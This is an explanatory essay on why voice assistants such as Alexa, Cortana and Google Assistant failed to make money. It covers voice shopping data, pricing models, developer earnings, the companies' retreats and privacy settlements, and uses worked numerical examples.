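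Few people shopped by voice. In a 2020 survey by the research firms eMarketer and Bizrate Insights, cited by Fortune, 2 per cent of respondents said they used voice shopping regularly and 63 per cent had no interest in it. Dashbot (2019), which analyses the use of voice apps, surveyed speaker owners three years in a row and concluded in the third that buying through the devices had declined.

These surveys measure different things. "Regularly" is a stricter test than "ever", and some surveys covered only people who owned a speaker. The best figure Ba and colleagues cite for actual buying is that 15 per cent of American owners made a purchase by voice each month in 2018, up from 13.6 per cent a year earlier. If that share had kept rising by 1.4 percentage points a year, it would have reached half of owners in 2043.

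People had good reasons to avoid buying by voice, since they could not see the product or read the reviews. Ba and colleagues cite six experiments by Munz and Morwitz, in which people found the same information harder to process when they heard it than when they read it, and research showing that people usually make worse choices when they are given options one at a time than all at once. One voice app developer suggested that people might also worry that anyone in the room could spend the owner's money.

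However, Ba and colleagues also cite a study by Sun and colleagues showing that owning Alibaba's smart speaker increased how much people in China bought. An online shop can therefore gain sales from a speaker, though perhaps not enough to pay for the assistant.

### One offer at a time

Ba and colleagues built a mathematical model of what changes when a shop sells through speech. An assistant offers a customer several products, one at a time, and sets a price for each. The seller knows product i's cost, cᵢ, and can estimate its value to the customer, vᵢ, from her request and past purchases. Once she has heard about the product, she also has a reaction to it, εᵢ, which the seller cannot observe, so its full value to her is vᵢ + εᵢ. If she refuses an offer, she cannot return to it. She then stays to consider the next one with probability ρ, which measures her patience, and otherwise leaves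 without buying.

A sensible customer buys if her gain, vᵢ + εᵢ − pᵢ, is at least what she can expect from waiting, ρVᵢ₊₁, where pᵢ is the price and Vᵢ₊₁ is the gain she expects from the remaining offers. The seller makes a similar comparison when it sets the price, so Ba and colleagues solve the problem backwards, starting with the last product.

The answer is simplest if the private reactions follow an exponential distribution, in which small values are common and large ones increasingly rare. If the average reaction is worth m dollars, the best price, the chance of a sale (Pᵢ) and the expected profit are

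pᵢ = cᵢ + m + ρVᵢ₊₁

Pᵢ = exp((vᵢ − cᵢ)/m − 1) × exp(−2ρVᵢ₊₁/m)

Vᵢ = m × Pᵢ + ρVᵢ₊₁

Here exp(x) means e, about 2.718, raised to the power x, and V is zero once the products run out. V is both the customer's expected gain and the seller's expected profit, because the two are equal. In this case, each side therefore gets half of the total, which economists call the surplus, however patient the customer is and whatever order the products come in.

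Suppose a seller has two products, each with v equal to its cost, m is $10, and the customer has a 50 per cent chance of staying for a second offer. The best price for the second product is $10 above cost. The chance of a sale is exp(−1), or 37 per cent, so the expected profit is $3.68. The seller can ask slightly more for the first product because it may get to make another offer. It asks $10 plus half of $3.68, or $11.84 above cost, and the customer accepts with a probability of about 25 per cent. The expected profit from the whole conversation is 0.255 × $10 + 0.5 × $3.68, or $4.39, and the customer's expected gain is the same. The second product adds only 71 cents to the $3.68 that a single offer would have earned.

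The same formulas give the expected profit with three such products, for customers of different patience.

| Chance that the customer stays for the next offer | Profit with one product | Profit with three products | Added by the two extra products |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $3.68 | $3.79 | $0.11 |
| 50% | $3.68 | $4.57 | $0.89 |
| 90% | $3.68 | $6.13 | $2.45 |

An online shop's main advantage is its range, which is worth little when the customer will listen to only one or two items. Ba and colleagues find that the assistant should offer the most valuable product first to an impatient customer and last to an extremely patient one. Someone talking to a speaker while cooking is presumably closer to the impatient customer.

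In Ba and colleagues' model, a web page serves the seller better than a voice assistant does. Amazon and Google had hoped, and regulators had feared, that choosing what the customer heard would give the assistant's owner unusual power over her. The page generally produces higher profits, and in the examples they computed it also gives the seller a larger share of the surplus. They attribute this to the page committing the seller to a whole set of prices at once, which strengthens its position, while an assistant sets prices one by one as the conversation goes on. The seller's share also depends on how much it knows. If it could predict the customer's reaction exactly, it would keep the entire surplus.

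Ba and colleagues did not test this theoretical result on sales data. Their model also assumes that a customer who loses patience buys nothing, but an Echo owner could order the same batteries from Amazon's app on her phone. Amazon therefore often lost nothing when a voice sale fell through and often gained little when one succeeded.

### Advertising and subscriptions

Advertising pays for Google's search engine, but it suited speakers badly. Amazon tried playing advertisements through them, found that this bothered users, and limited the practice, according to Kanebridge News. Listeners have to wait for an advert to end instead of skipping it as they would on a web page, and even a ten-second advert makes a half-minute exchange much longer. The requests were also worth little to advertisers. Asking for the lights to go off shows no interest in buying anything, unlike searching for hotels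 in Lisbon, which people probably do when they are about to pay for one.

Subscriptions did somewhat better. The Echo team's estimates of downstream impact included some income from Amazon's $10-a-month music service. But attempts to sell other services through Alexa, such as home security, had little success.

The Ring doorbell camera and the Kindle both made a profit, and both brought in money after the device was sold. More than half of Ring's customers paid for a security subscription, and Kindle owners bought e-books. The customers who used these devices most were also likely to keep paying Amazon. By contrast, an Echo owner could talk to Alexa twenty times a day for years without paying anything beyond the price of the speaker.

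Amazon could have charged for Alexa itself, but it did not do so until 2025. Competition probably made charging harder. Google's speaker set timers and played music just as well, and owners' phones had free assistants that could do most of the same things. Any company that charged for such basic services would have given its customers a reason to switch.

### What outside developers earned

Amazon had also hoped that skills would become a business like Apple's App Store. For *Voice App Developer Experiences with Alexa and Google Assistant* (2023), Abdi, Seymour and colleagues interviewed 30 people who had built skills or Google's equivalent, half of them as part of their job. They used the first three interviews to refine their questions and analysed the other 27.

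Almost none of the hobbyists had made any money. Amazon paid many of them in credits for its cloud computing service, which often only covered the cost of running their own skills. It also offered small bounties for skills in areas that interested it, and one developer had worked for "some T-shirts or socks".

The professionals had few good ways to earn either. Google banned advertising in voice apps, and Amazon allowed it in some skills only after the interviews were over. That left selling things inside the skill. One developer said that about two thirds of the users who agreed to buy dropped out while the skill was connecting, and two thirds of the rest dropped out while paying, so about one in nine completed the purchase. The professionals complained that Amazon and Google had neglected the payment process. Voice apps also had too few users to make up for such losses with volume, as phone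 apps can.

Amazon also ran a rewards programme that paid the makers of the most successful skills directly. The same developer received "nearly 30 grand a month" from it at its peak. By the time of the interviews, the monthly payment was seldom more than a thousand, although more people were using the skills. An app store normally takes a share of what developers earn, but Amazon had been paying developers to stay, and when it reduced the payments they had little other income.

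Many of the smaller developers left. One gave up his own business for a job at a bank and described the market as "a total car crash". At a conference on voice games, he had heard a speaker who said he was earning dozens of dollars a month after four or five years of making Alexa games. Developers struggled partly because it was hard to find users. A phone app leaves an icon on the screen, but people have to remember that a skill exists and what it is called, and the device owners Dashbot surveyed reported the same problem. Some developers also distrusted Amazon. One said that Amazon rejected a skill under a newly written rule, and that about six weeks later a company Amazon owned released a skill with the same feature.

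The skills that paid best were those large companies used to answer customers who would otherwise have telephoned. They saved the companies money rather than selling anything, and the companies kept the savings. One developer said moving even half a per cent of callers to Alexa would save a client thousands a day.

Abdi and colleagues argue that weak earnings also harmed privacy, because they gave small developers a reason to try riskier ways of making money, which Amazon and Google did little to detect. Their interviews offer only indirect support. Developers admitted to copying privacy policies from other websites and to arranging updates so that Amazon would not have to approve the skill again. But they seem to have done this to save effort and avoid delays, and the professionals said they wanted as little personal data as possible. Asking for data also drove users away, and one developer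 could rarely get more than 1 per cent of users to link an account to a skill. Developers clearly had the motive, but the interviews do not show how many acted on it.

### The cost of answering

Amazon had planned to make money "when people use our devices", according to an internal document quoted in the report that Slashdot summarised. But use cost Amazon money, because its data centres had to process nearly every request, including those that could not lead to a sale.

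Each request cost Amazon little, but the costs added up. At a tenth of a cent per request (an invented figure), a household that made 18 requests a day would cost Amazon $6.57 a year, and one that had stopped using its speaker would cost almost nothing. After five years, the first household would have cost about $33, more than the $22 Amazon charged for an Echo Dot on Prime Day in 2019.

Amazon also had staff and other fixed costs that did not depend on how much people used Alexa. It projected these at $4.2 billion for 2021, according to documents described by Voicebot, although Amazon disputed some of the figures. Amazon said that tens of millions of customers used Alexa every day. If that meant 50 million, each would have had to bring in $84 of extra profit a year to cover the fixed costs alone. According to Popular Science's *Alexa, why are you losing so much money?*, the extra profit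 from Alexa users' other spending at Amazon fell far short of the assistant's cost.

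## When did each company retreat, and why?

Microsoft gave up first. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in January 2019 that the company had decided against competing with Alexa, and Microsoft spent the next five years removing Cortana from its products. Facebook abandoned its home device in 2022. Amazon and Google cut back heavily from 2022 but kept their assistants, while Apple and the Chinese companies carried on.

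### Microsoft's search for somewhere to put Cortana

Microsoft introduced Cortana in April 2014, seven months before Amazon announced the Echo. According to Microsoft's *Weekend Reading*, the company planned to release a test version in the United States first, launch fully there and in Britain and China later that year, and add other countries in 2015. Few people used Windows Phone, so Cortana gained a large audience only in July 2015, when Microsoft put it in the search box on the Windows 10 desktop.

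Microsoft also tried to reach people through its rivals' phones. In May 2015 it announced a companion app for iPhone and Android. According to The Next Web's *You can now get Microsoft’s Cortana assistant on iOS and Android* (2015), the app came out in the United States and China that December. It could track flights and parcels and search the web with Bing, but it could not turn off a phone's Wi-Fi. Worse, saying "Hey Cortana" did nothing, according to BetaNews' *Microsoft rolls out Cortana to iOS and Android*. Owners had to find and open the app, on phones that already had Siri or Google's voice search a button away.

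Cortana worked better on Cyanogen OS, a variant of Android whose developer had partnered with Microsoft. There it could respond to its wake word from any screen and change the phone's settings. This suggests that much of the trouble on ordinary phones came from Apple's and Google's control of the operating system.

The app never caught on. Sensor Tower, a firm that tracks app downloads, estimated that installations peaked at 750,000 in the last quarter of 2016 and fell to 46,000 in the second quarter of 2020, according to Digital Trends. The total since launch was about 6.5 million. Microsoft claimed 148 million active Cortana users by October 2017, so the great majority must have been on PCs. It did not define an active user, and on PCs Cortana shared a search box with ordinary file and program search.

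### One speaker and a deal with Amazon

Microsoft's *Hey Cortana, set a reminder* announced the only smart speaker that ever ran Cortana, the Harman Kardon Invoke. It went on sale in the United States on 22 October 2017 for $199.95. Harman Kardon, an audio brand Samsung had acquired earlier that year, made the speaker, and Microsoft supplied the assistant. The Invoke had seven microphones and six powered speaker units, and it could play music, control lights, read out a work calendar and make free phone calls through Skype. By then Amazon had sold an estimated 15 million Echos, according to *Microsoft’s Answer to Amazon Echo Will Be Available Soon* (Darrow, 2017), and Google Home, which had launched at $129, was a distant second.

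Microsoft weakened the case for buying the Invoke less than eight weeks before it went on sale. Microsoft's *Hey Cortana, open Alexa* (2017) announced a partnership that would make each company's assistant available on the other's devices. An Echo owner would be able to say "Alexa, open Cortana" and ask when the day's first meeting was, and a Windows PC user could say "Hey Cortana, open Alexa" and order nappies from Amazon. People who wanted Cortana in the kitchen could therefore expect to get it on an Echo, which did much more than the Invoke.

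Linking Alexa and Cortana gave Amazon better access to people's work calendars and email, and gave Microsoft a shop and a successful speaker, neither of which it had. Fortune (2017) put Amazon's share of the smart speaker market at 70 per cent. Jeff Bezos said he hoped the arrangement would inspire Apple and Google, but he had not invited them to join. Amazon and Microsoft had promised the link for late 2017. It arrived as a public preview almost a year after the announcement, according to PhoneArena's *Nearly one-year after announcement, Alexa and Cortana are integrated*, and users still had to ask one assistant to open the other.

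### Nadella's announcement

In November 2018 Javier Soltero, who had recently taken charge of Cortana, said he was leaving Microsoft. Two months later Nadella told journalists that Microsoft had considered whether to make Cortana a skill that Alexa users could call or to compete with Alexa. "We, quite frankly, decided that we would do the former," he said, according to Business Insider. He also wanted Cortana on Google Assistant, just as Microsoft already sold Office to iPhone and Android users.

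Nadella said Microsoft should enter a market only if it could do something there that others could not, and he doubted that it could in speakers. According to Quartz, he also told the journalists that day that Microsoft had made "a bunch of mistakes" by deciding to "enter every category just because we are a software company".

### How Microsoft dismantled Cortana

| When | What Microsoft removed |
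|---|---|
| April 2019 | Cortana's place in the Windows 10 search box |
| Spring 2020 | Music, smart-home control and outside skills in the new Windows 10 version; Cortana in Microsoft's home-screen app for Android |
| September 2020 | Support for all outside skills |
| Early 2021 | The iPhone and Android apps; Cortana on the Invoke |
| August 2023 | The Windows app |
| Autumn 2023 | Cortana in the mobile versions of Teams, Outlook and Microsoft 365, and in Teams meeting-room equipment |
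| June 2024 | Voice search and the reading aloud of emails in Outlook's mobile app |

Microsoft presented the first of these cuts as a change of purpose. Its *Cortana in the upcoming Windows 10 release* (2020) described Cortana as a "personal productivity assistant" for Microsoft 365, the company's subscription package of office software. Americans could use it to check their calendars, find files and write quick emails. In other countries, the new version could at first only chat and answer questions through Bing.

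Microsoft explained the consumer cuts by saying that it was changing features "with lower usage" so that it could concentrate on work. From 25 February 2021 it sent the Invoke an update that turned it into an ordinary Bluetooth speaker, and it gave a gift card to American owners who had been using Cortana on it. Microsoft said that most owners mainly used the Invoke to play music and that few used it for the work tasks on which Cortana now concentrated. Amazon had spent far more on the Echo and found that people used it in much the same way.

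Sources disagree on when Microsoft ended support for the Cortana app on Windows. Microsoft's *End of support for Cortana* gives the date as spring 2023, but Android Authority (2023) followed the announcements as they appeared. In early June Microsoft said support would end late in the year, and in August it changed the date to that month. August is the better date, because the app still worked in June. Microsoft directed users to Copilot, its new assistant based on a language model, and to Voice access, a tool for operating a PC by speech.

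### Why Microsoft left

Cortana failed on phones because Microsoft had no successful phone, but that does not explain why it also failed on smart speakers, a market Amazon led without a phone business.

Microsoft was late with a speaker, though not with an assistant. The Invoke launched almost three years after the Echo. Google took two years and still became Amazon's main rival, so a late start did not rule out success. But Google followed its first speaker with a small, cheap one and kept cutting prices, whereas Microsoft had a single $200 model made by another company. Thurrott's *It's Official* disputed Nadella's account on these grounds, arguing that Microsoft "never made any serious effort to compete" and had let the market slip away years earlier.

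Windows Phone probably explains why Microsoft did not make that effort. In 2015 Microsoft wrote off about $7.6 billion, mostly the cost of buying Nokia's phone business the year before. It had learned how expensive it is to be a distant third in hardware, behind companies that already have the customers and outside developers. In speakers it would also have had to match Amazon's and Google's below-cost prices, without Amazon's store or Google's advertising business to justify the losses.

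Microsoft had a better use for the money in business software. Nadella said that Cortana "needs to be that skill" for anyone who subscribed to Office 365, then the name of its office package. Subscribers already paid every month, so Cortana only had to make the subscription a little more valuable, which is why Microsoft cut its music features and kept its calendar features. That choice does not show that Cortana succeeded at work, and Microsoft later removed it from Outlook and Teams too, once it had language models to offer. The simplest reading is that Microsoft had no good reason to be in the speaker market, learned this at little expense, and spent the following years moving Cortana's remaining users to something it could sell.

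### Amazon after Bezos

Andy Jassy replaced Bezos as Amazon's chief executive in July 2021. He had run Amazon's cloud business, which made most of the company's profit, and soon after taking over he reviewed the profitability of every line of business. Devices had lost more than $25 billion in the five years to the end of 2021. According to the Wall Street Journal investigation in Kanebridge News, managers disbanded teams working on new devices that had no clear way to make a profit, and told the teams behind older devices to find sources of revenue.

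Amazon's treatment of Glow, a video-calling device for children and their relatives, shows how much its rules for devices had changed. Amazon lost money on every Glow it sold and did not recover the loss from use or from its content fee. Jassy wanted the product to be profitable before counting any downstream impact. Amazon cancelled Glow in October 2022, a year after launch. It ended its Halo fitness tracker in 2023 and a business version of its Astro robot in 2024. Dave Limp, who had run the devices division throughout its expansion, left in late 2023 after more than 13 years at Amazon.

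People familiar with the devices unit told the Journal that Bezos had protected it as its losses mounted, but Amazon denied this. His support may have weakened before he left. TechSpot's *Amazon's hardware group faces steep losses, Alexa monetization efforts flounder* reported that Amazon froze hiring for Alexa in 2019 and that Bezos reportedly lost interest shortly afterwards. If there was a freeze, it cannot have lasted, since Limp counted well over 10,000 people working on Alexa in October 2021. Amazon made large cuts only under Jassy.

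Amazon's layoffs began in November 2022, when press reports said that it would cut about 10,000 office staff, with the devices division hit hardest. Jassy raised the company-wide total to more than 18,000 in January 2023, and Amazon cut several hundred more Alexa jobs that November. In a memo to staff quoted in Fox Business' *Amazon Alexa on track to lose $10 billion this year* (2022), he blamed the economy and said that Amazon still had "conviction in pursuing" Alexa. Carpenter (2022) pointed out in *Alexa, why is your department shrinking?* that improving Alexa enough to earn money would have needed more staff and spending, both of which Jassy was trying to reduce.

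### The $10 billion figure

*Amazon is on pace to lose $10 billion this year from Alexa*, Nguyen and Kim's original report in Business Insider, gave the figure as a November projection of the 2022 loss for Alexa and other devices together. Many accounts of the layoffs said instead that Alexa lost $10 billion in 2022.

The same report said that Worldwide Digital, a unit that included Alexa, other devices and Amazon's film and television service, Prime Video, had an operating loss of $3 billion in the first quarter of 2022. A person familiar with the unit said that most of the loss came from Alexa and other devices. Four such quarters would total $12 billion, and devices would have to account for five sixths of that to reach $10 billion, so the two figures are roughly consistent. Nobody outside Amazon knows how much the devices business ended up losing that year, or how much of the loss was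 due to Alexa.

Even the more cautious figure would be about twice the annual losses in 2018 and 2019. With hundreds of millions of Alexa devices already in people's homes, Amazon chose to rebuild the assistant around a language model and charge for it rather than close it down. It launched the new version, Alexa+, in 2025. Jassy named it first among the company's achievements in Amazon (2025), a report on the first quarter's results.

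### Google, Facebook and Samsung

Google withdrew by supporting fewer things. In June 2023 it closed Conversational Actions, its equivalent of Alexa skills, a year after announcing that it would. It stopped updating the software on smart displays that Lenovo, LG and JBL had built around Google Assistant. In January 2024 it removed 17 Assistant features that it said few people used, and laid off hundreds of people, including some who worked on the Assistant. In March 2025 it announced that Gemini, its assistant based on a language model, would replace Google Assistant on phones.

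Google mostly cut what it had added to compete for developers and hardware partners. It kept the parts that protected its search engine, including an assistant on Android phones and Google-branded speakers.

Facebook retreated twice. It began testing its first assistant, M, in Messenger in August 2015. M took typed requests, so it was not a voice assistant, but it was an ambitious attempt at the same job. It could book restaurants, buy presents and arrange deliveries because Facebook's employees did much of the work, which also made each additional user expensive. Facebook offered M to only a small group in California and closed it in January 2018.

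Portal, the video-calling screen, went on sale that November. In 2022 Facebook, which had renamed itself Meta the year before, tried to turn Portal into a product for businesses. It abandoned Portal in November, the same week it laid off 11,000 people. Andrew Bosworth, its chief technology officer, told staff that succeeding with businesses would take too long and cost too much. Nadella had made a similar judgement nearly four years earlier, before Microsoft had spent much on speakers.

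Samsung showed a Bixby speaker, the Galaxy Home, in August 2018 but never put it on general sale. It added a Bixby button to its phones in 2017 and began dropping it from new models in 2019. On the Galaxy S25, released in 2025, holding down the side button opened Google's Gemini by default. Bixby remained on Samsung's phones, televisions and appliances. Samsung already paid for the hardware and already had Google's assistant on its phones, so it could put less effort into Bixby and still offer its customers an assistant.

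### The companies that stayed

Apple's one clear retreat was discontinuing the original HomePod, an expensive speaker, in March 2021. It kept the smaller, cheaper HomePod mini and brought back a full-size model in January 2023. Siri was never at risk in the same way, because iPhone sales funded it and an iPhone without an assistant would have looked inferior to an Android phone. Apple had no per-user losses to explain to shareholders, but for the same reason it had little pressure to make Siri much better.

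In China, Baidu, Alibaba and Xiaomi also stayed. They had fought their own price war, in which Alibaba cut its speaker from 499 yuan to 99 yuan for the 2017 Singles' Day sale. In 2020, Alibaba said it would invest another 10 billion yuan (about $1.4 billion) in content and technology for the speaker. Outside investors bought into Baidu's speaker business at a valuation of about $5 billion in 2021. All three companies have since added language models to their assistants.

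Their persistence is harder to explain than Apple's. It helped that Amazon and Google were absent, which left three local companies to divide a large market. Xiaomi had a reason much like Apple's, because it sold the lamps, air conditioners and rice cookers that its assistant controlled. Alibaba, like Amazon, hoped that its speaker would lead people to buy more from its shop, and the research showing that the speaker increased its customers' purchases suggests that this hope had some basis.

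### When should a company give up?

Economists call a contest like this a war of attrition: rivals lose money until all but one give up, and the survivor takes the prize. In the simplest version, two companies each decide once a year whether to stay. A company that stays loses c dollars over the year. With probability h its rival quits, and the company that stayed wins a market worth V. Staying for another year makes sense if

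h × V ≥ c

The formula leaves out money already lost, because quitting would not bring it back. A company that has lost $10 billion therefore faces the same choice as one that has lost nothing, if their prospects are the same.

The table applies the rule to an invented company.

| Situation | Chance that the rival quits this year | Value of winning | Expected gain from staying | Loss from staying | Best choice |
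|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the contest | 15% | $20 billion | $3 billion | $2 billion | Stay |
| The rival proves stubborn | 5% | $20 billion | $1 billion | $2 billion | Quit |
| Customers turn out to buy little | 15% | $8 billion | $1.2 billion | $2 billion | Quit |
| The same, after halving the cost | 15% | $8 billion | $1.2 billion | $1 billion | Stay |

The second row resembles Microsoft's position in 2019. Amazon had set no deadline for profit, and Bezos was known to be patient, so Microsoft had little reason to expect Amazon to quit soon. Google was also unlikely to leave because it was defending its search business. Microsoft saw less to gain than they did, since it had nothing that a speaker would help sell or protect.

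Amazon's course is closer to the last two rows. The prize shrank when people did not shop by voice, and layoffs were a way to make staying worthwhile. The rule also shows how an overly generous estimate of downstream impact can make staying look justified when it isn't. With a prize of $8 billion and a true loss of $2 billion a year, a company should stay only if its rival has at least a 25 per cent chance of quitting within the year. If its teams estimate the loss at $500 million, the required chance falls to about 6 per cent. Jassy's insistence on leaving downstream impact out therefore made staying harder to justify.

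Two companies can each lose a great deal in such a contest even if neither makes a mistake in any single year. If the prize is $20 billion and each company loses $2 billion a year by staying, then staying and quitting are equally good choices when the rival has a 10 per cent chance of quitting that year. If each does quit with that probability every year, the chance that both are still competing after one year is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81 per cent. The chance that both last five years is about 35 per cent, and by then each has lost $10 billion. The chance that both last ten years is about 12 per cent, and by then each has lost $20 billion, as much as the prize is worth.

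The rule is simpler than the real decision. A company that expects its rival to weaken next year might stay longer than the rule suggests, and a company with several rivals needs all of them to leave. Rising interest rates, a cause outside the contest, also affected the timing. Facebook and Amazon both made large cuts in November 2022, and Google announced 12,000 layoffs two months later, after American rates had risen from near zero to about 4 per cent in a year. Higher rates reduce the present value of distant profits. A prize of $20 billion that arrives in ten years is worth about $16.4 billion today at an interest rate of 2 per cent, and $12.3 billion at 5 per cent. The rise cannot explain Microsoft's decision, which came nearly four years before the November 2022 cuts and well before rates rose.

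The biggest departure from the theory is that outlasting Microsoft and Facebook in speakers did not make speakers profitable for Amazon and Google. The companies had been competing to control shopping and searching by voice, and a rival's exit was worth little because people did so little of either.

### Should the largest company leave first?

Economic theory does not always predict that the weakest company will give up first. *Exit* (Ghemawat and Nalebuff, 1985) models a declining industry in which companies differ in size but have the same cost per unit, and finds that the largest company leaves first.

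Suppose, with invented figures, that a large factory costs $10 million a year to keep open, a small one costs $4 million, and neither can run at part capacity. A company with the market to itself would take in $12 million this year and $1 million less each year after that. The large factory would lose money in the fourth year even without a competitor, so its owner will have to close it by then. The small factory could then operate alone until sales fell to $4 million, making about $15 million in total. Its owner would therefore accept three years without any income, at a cost of $12 million, to outlast the large factory. The owner of the large factory can work this out too, and so closes it as soon as sharing the market means losing money.

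The opposite happened in smart speakers. Microsoft and Facebook, which had sold few devices, left altogether, while Amazon, which had sold the most, stayed. Part of the reason is that the market had stopped growing quickly but was not yet in the steady decline that the theory assumes. The costs also differed from those of the two factories. A company needs much the same engineers to build an assistant for one million homes as for 100 million. If they cost $1 billion a year, that is $1,000 per home in the first case and $10 in the second. Ghemawat and Nalebuff allow that such economies of scale can reverse their result, though their numerical examples suggest that the large company's cost advantage may have to be surprisingly big, as it often is in software.

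Ghemawat and Nalebuff's later paper, *The Devolution of Declining Industries* (1990), fits Amazon better. In its model, companies can shrink gradually, and the largest cut first and keep cutting until they are the size of their smaller rivals. Amazon made the deepest known cuts of any company that stayed, although it remained by far the largest seller in the United States. Lieberman (1990), in *Exit from Declining Industries*, tested these ideas on 30 chemical products and found some support for both views. Most of the companies that left were small, but among plants of the same size, those owned by large companies with several plants were more likely to close. The race among voice assistants looks similar, with small competitors leaving and large ones closing products.

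A company's share of the speaker market is a poor guide to whether it could afford to continue. Microsoft was one of the most valuable companies in the world in January 2019 and could have paid for years of losses. Apple had a small share of speakers but no reason to leave, because it was selling iPhones. The order of retreat more closely follows how much an assistant added to something the company already sold. By that measure, Microsoft's Cortana and Facebook's Portal were the easiest to give up.

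## Did privacy harms or missing revenue end the race?

Missing revenue explains the retreats much better than privacy does. Microsoft stopped competing with Alexa three months before the 2019 privacy disclosures. Two years after them, Amazon still had well over 10,000 people working on Alexa, and customers had bought more speakers in the meantime. But missing revenue cannot explain everything, because Amazon lost billions for years before it cut back. Privacy worries deterred some people from buying a speaker and probably made it harder to earn money from people who already had one.

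### What each explanation predicts

| | If privacy harms ended the race | If missing revenue ended it |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Companies cut back soon after April 2019, or when the penalties arrived | Companies cut back when managers lost patience with the losses |
| First to leave | Companies whose recordings caused the most outrage | Companies whose other products gained least from an assistant |
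| Demand | Sales and use fall, most of all where the scandal was best known | Sales and use may keep rising, because use earns little |
| Executives' reasons | Lost trust, regulation, legal costs | Costs, priorities, slow returns |

Rising sales after 2019 would count against the privacy explanation but would do little to support the missing-revenue explanation, which is compatible with almost any level of sales.

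### When companies left, and in what order

Satya Nadella announced Microsoft's decision in January 2019, before Bloomberg reported on Alexa's reviewers that April. A French digital rights group had published a Cortana reviewer's account eight months before the announcement, so Microsoft may have known that using reviewers could cause trouble. But it kept using them for more than a year after the decision, which suggests that concern about reviewers was not the reason for it.

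Amazon began its large cuts in November 2022, three years and seven months after Bloomberg's report. The hiring freeze that Amazon reportedly imposed on Alexa in 2019 fits the privacy explanation best, but the freeze, if it happened, did not last. Facebook stopped transcribing users' audio in August 2019 but kept selling Portal for another three years.

The order in which companies left the market does not fit the privacy explanation either. The scandal began with Amazon's reviewers, and Amazon adopted a weaker policy than Apple or Google, yet it remained the largest seller in the United States. The 2019 disclosures did not concern the Chinese companies, which also stayed in the market. That fits the privacy explanation, but they had commercial reasons to stay as well.

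Smaller speaker makers were leaving too. The technology research firm Omdia reported in *Smart speaker shipments in 2Q22 exceeded 33M* (2022) that 34 brands, or 46 per cent of those it tracked, had released no new smart speaker since 2018, and another 12 had released none since 2019. A brand whose last speaker came out in late 2018 could have given up before or after the disclosures, so these figures fit both explanations.

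### Shipments after the disclosures

Companies shipped 146.9 million smart speakers worldwide in 2019, 70 per cent more than in 2018, according to estimates by the research firm Strategy Analytics that VentureBeat reported. Quarterly shipments reached a record 55.7 million in the last three months of the year, after the public had learned about the reviewers at all five companies.

Much of this growth came from Baidu, Alibaba and Xiaomi. Amazon's share of the world market fell from 33.7 to 26.2 per cent, and Google's from 25.9 to 20.3 per cent. Because the market grew by 70 per cent, both companies still shipped about a third more speakers than the year before.

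The quarterly figures give some reason to think the scandal hurt sales. Amazon's shipments grew by only 16 per cent in the last quarter and Google's by 20 per cent. The annual totals imply that both companies had grown by nearly half in the first nine months, so growth slowed sharply when people had most reason to be wary. But it would also have slowed if most keen buyers already had a speaker. Strategy Analytics itself blamed weak demand in North America and Europe, where buyers were choosing other brands.

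Worldwide sales kept growing after that. Paxton (2021), in *Alexa, tell me about the smart speaker market in 2021*, estimated 166.2 million shipments in 2020 and expected more than 186 million in 2021. But Omdia found that shipments in the United States fell 29 per cent, from 70.2 million in 2020, when the pandemic kept people at home, to 49.7 million in 2021. It described 2020 as an extreme outlier and 2021 as roughly level with 2019.

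The drop in Amazon's shipments was larger than the whole American decline. Shipments of speakers with Alexa fell by 52 per cent in 2021, while those with Google's assistant rose by 2 per cent and Apple's rose by 51 per cent. Amazon had the weakest privacy policy and Apple the strictest, but promotions and new models are a likelier cause of these swings. In the second quarter of 2022, when the policies had hardly changed, Omdia found Amazon's own speakers up 33 per cent on a year earlier, Google's down 31 per cent and Apple's down 57 per cent.

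### How many Americans owned one

Edison Research's *The Infinite Dial 2026* (2026) has the longest series on ownership. The company surveys Americans aged 12 and over each January.

| 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 18% | 23% | 27% | 33% | 35% | 36% | 34% | 35% | 39% |

Ownership grew by four percentage points in the year of the disclosures, compared with five the year before and six the year after. Differences that small are within the survey's margin of error. Growth stopped in about 2022, three years after the scandal.

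Other surveys give different figures, partly because of chance. NPR and Edison Research's *The Smart Audio Report Winter 2019*, a telephone survey of 1,002 adults around the start of 2020, found that 24 per cent owned a speaker, compared with 27 per cent in the January series. A sample of that size can easily be off by three points.

Surveys also count different things. EMARKETER (2026) counts adults who use a smart speaker at least once a month, which leaves out owners who don't use theirs. The market research firm Parks Associates counts households, and found that half of American homes with internet access had a smart speaker or smart display, according to Advanced Television's *Research* (2026). A family of four with one Echo counts as one household with a speaker, but perhaps only one of the four would tell Edison that they own one. Some gaps remain hard to explain. A 2024 Statista survey,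 described in Voronoi's *Alexa, What's America's Favorite Smart Speaker?* (2025), found that 75 per cent of adults owned no smart speaker, so at most a quarter had one, while Edison's figure was 34 per cent.

The rise to 39 per cent in 2026 may not be real, because Edison interviewed some people by telephone in 2025 but surveyed everyone online in 2026. A month later, Pew Research Center's *Roughly 1 in 3 U.S. adults have a smart speaker* (2026) put ownership among adults at 35 per cent.

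Most new speakers probably went to people who already had one, even while ownership was still rising. Ownership rose six points during 2020, or about 17 million people, but companies shipped 70 million speakers in the United States that year, about four for each new owner. In 2021 the ratio was about eight to one. The average owner had 1.7 devices in 2018 and 2.8 in 2023, according to MarketingCharts. This was bad for a plan that relied on later purchases, since a household with three Echos probably buys no more washing powder than it did with two.

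The British newspaper *The Guardian* broke the story about Siri, and British law on personal data was stricter than American law. Yet Edison Research's *UK Smart Speaker Ownership Outpaces U.S* (2025) reports that Britain trailed the United States in smart speaker ownership in 2021 but had since overtaken it. If the disclosures had set a limit on ownership, that limit should have appeared in Britain too.

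### Whether people used them less

Owners also reported doing more with their speakers. NPR and Edison Research's *The Smart Audio Report Spring 2022* (2022) found that owners made an average of 12.4 different types of request in a typical week, up from 7.5 in 2017. The survey counted each type once, so setting five timers counted as one, though Edison's press release described the figure as 12.4 tasks. Among people who used voice commands at all, 57 per cent did so every day, up from 52 per cent in spring 2020.

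These are people's own estimates, and the arm of NPR, an American public radio network, that sells its sponsorships published them. It had a reason to present a growing audience. Even so, the estimates show no sign that owners abandoned their speakers after 2019.

### Penalties compared with losses

Between 2023 and 2026, Amazon, Apple and Google agreed to pay a total of $188 million in the three settlements over recordings. Amazon's devices business lost an average of more than $5 billion a year from 2017 to 2021, or about $14 million a day. Amazon's $25 million penalty equalled less than two days of those losses, and all three settlements together equalled about two weeks. Amazon had made its first large cuts before any of the three companies settled.

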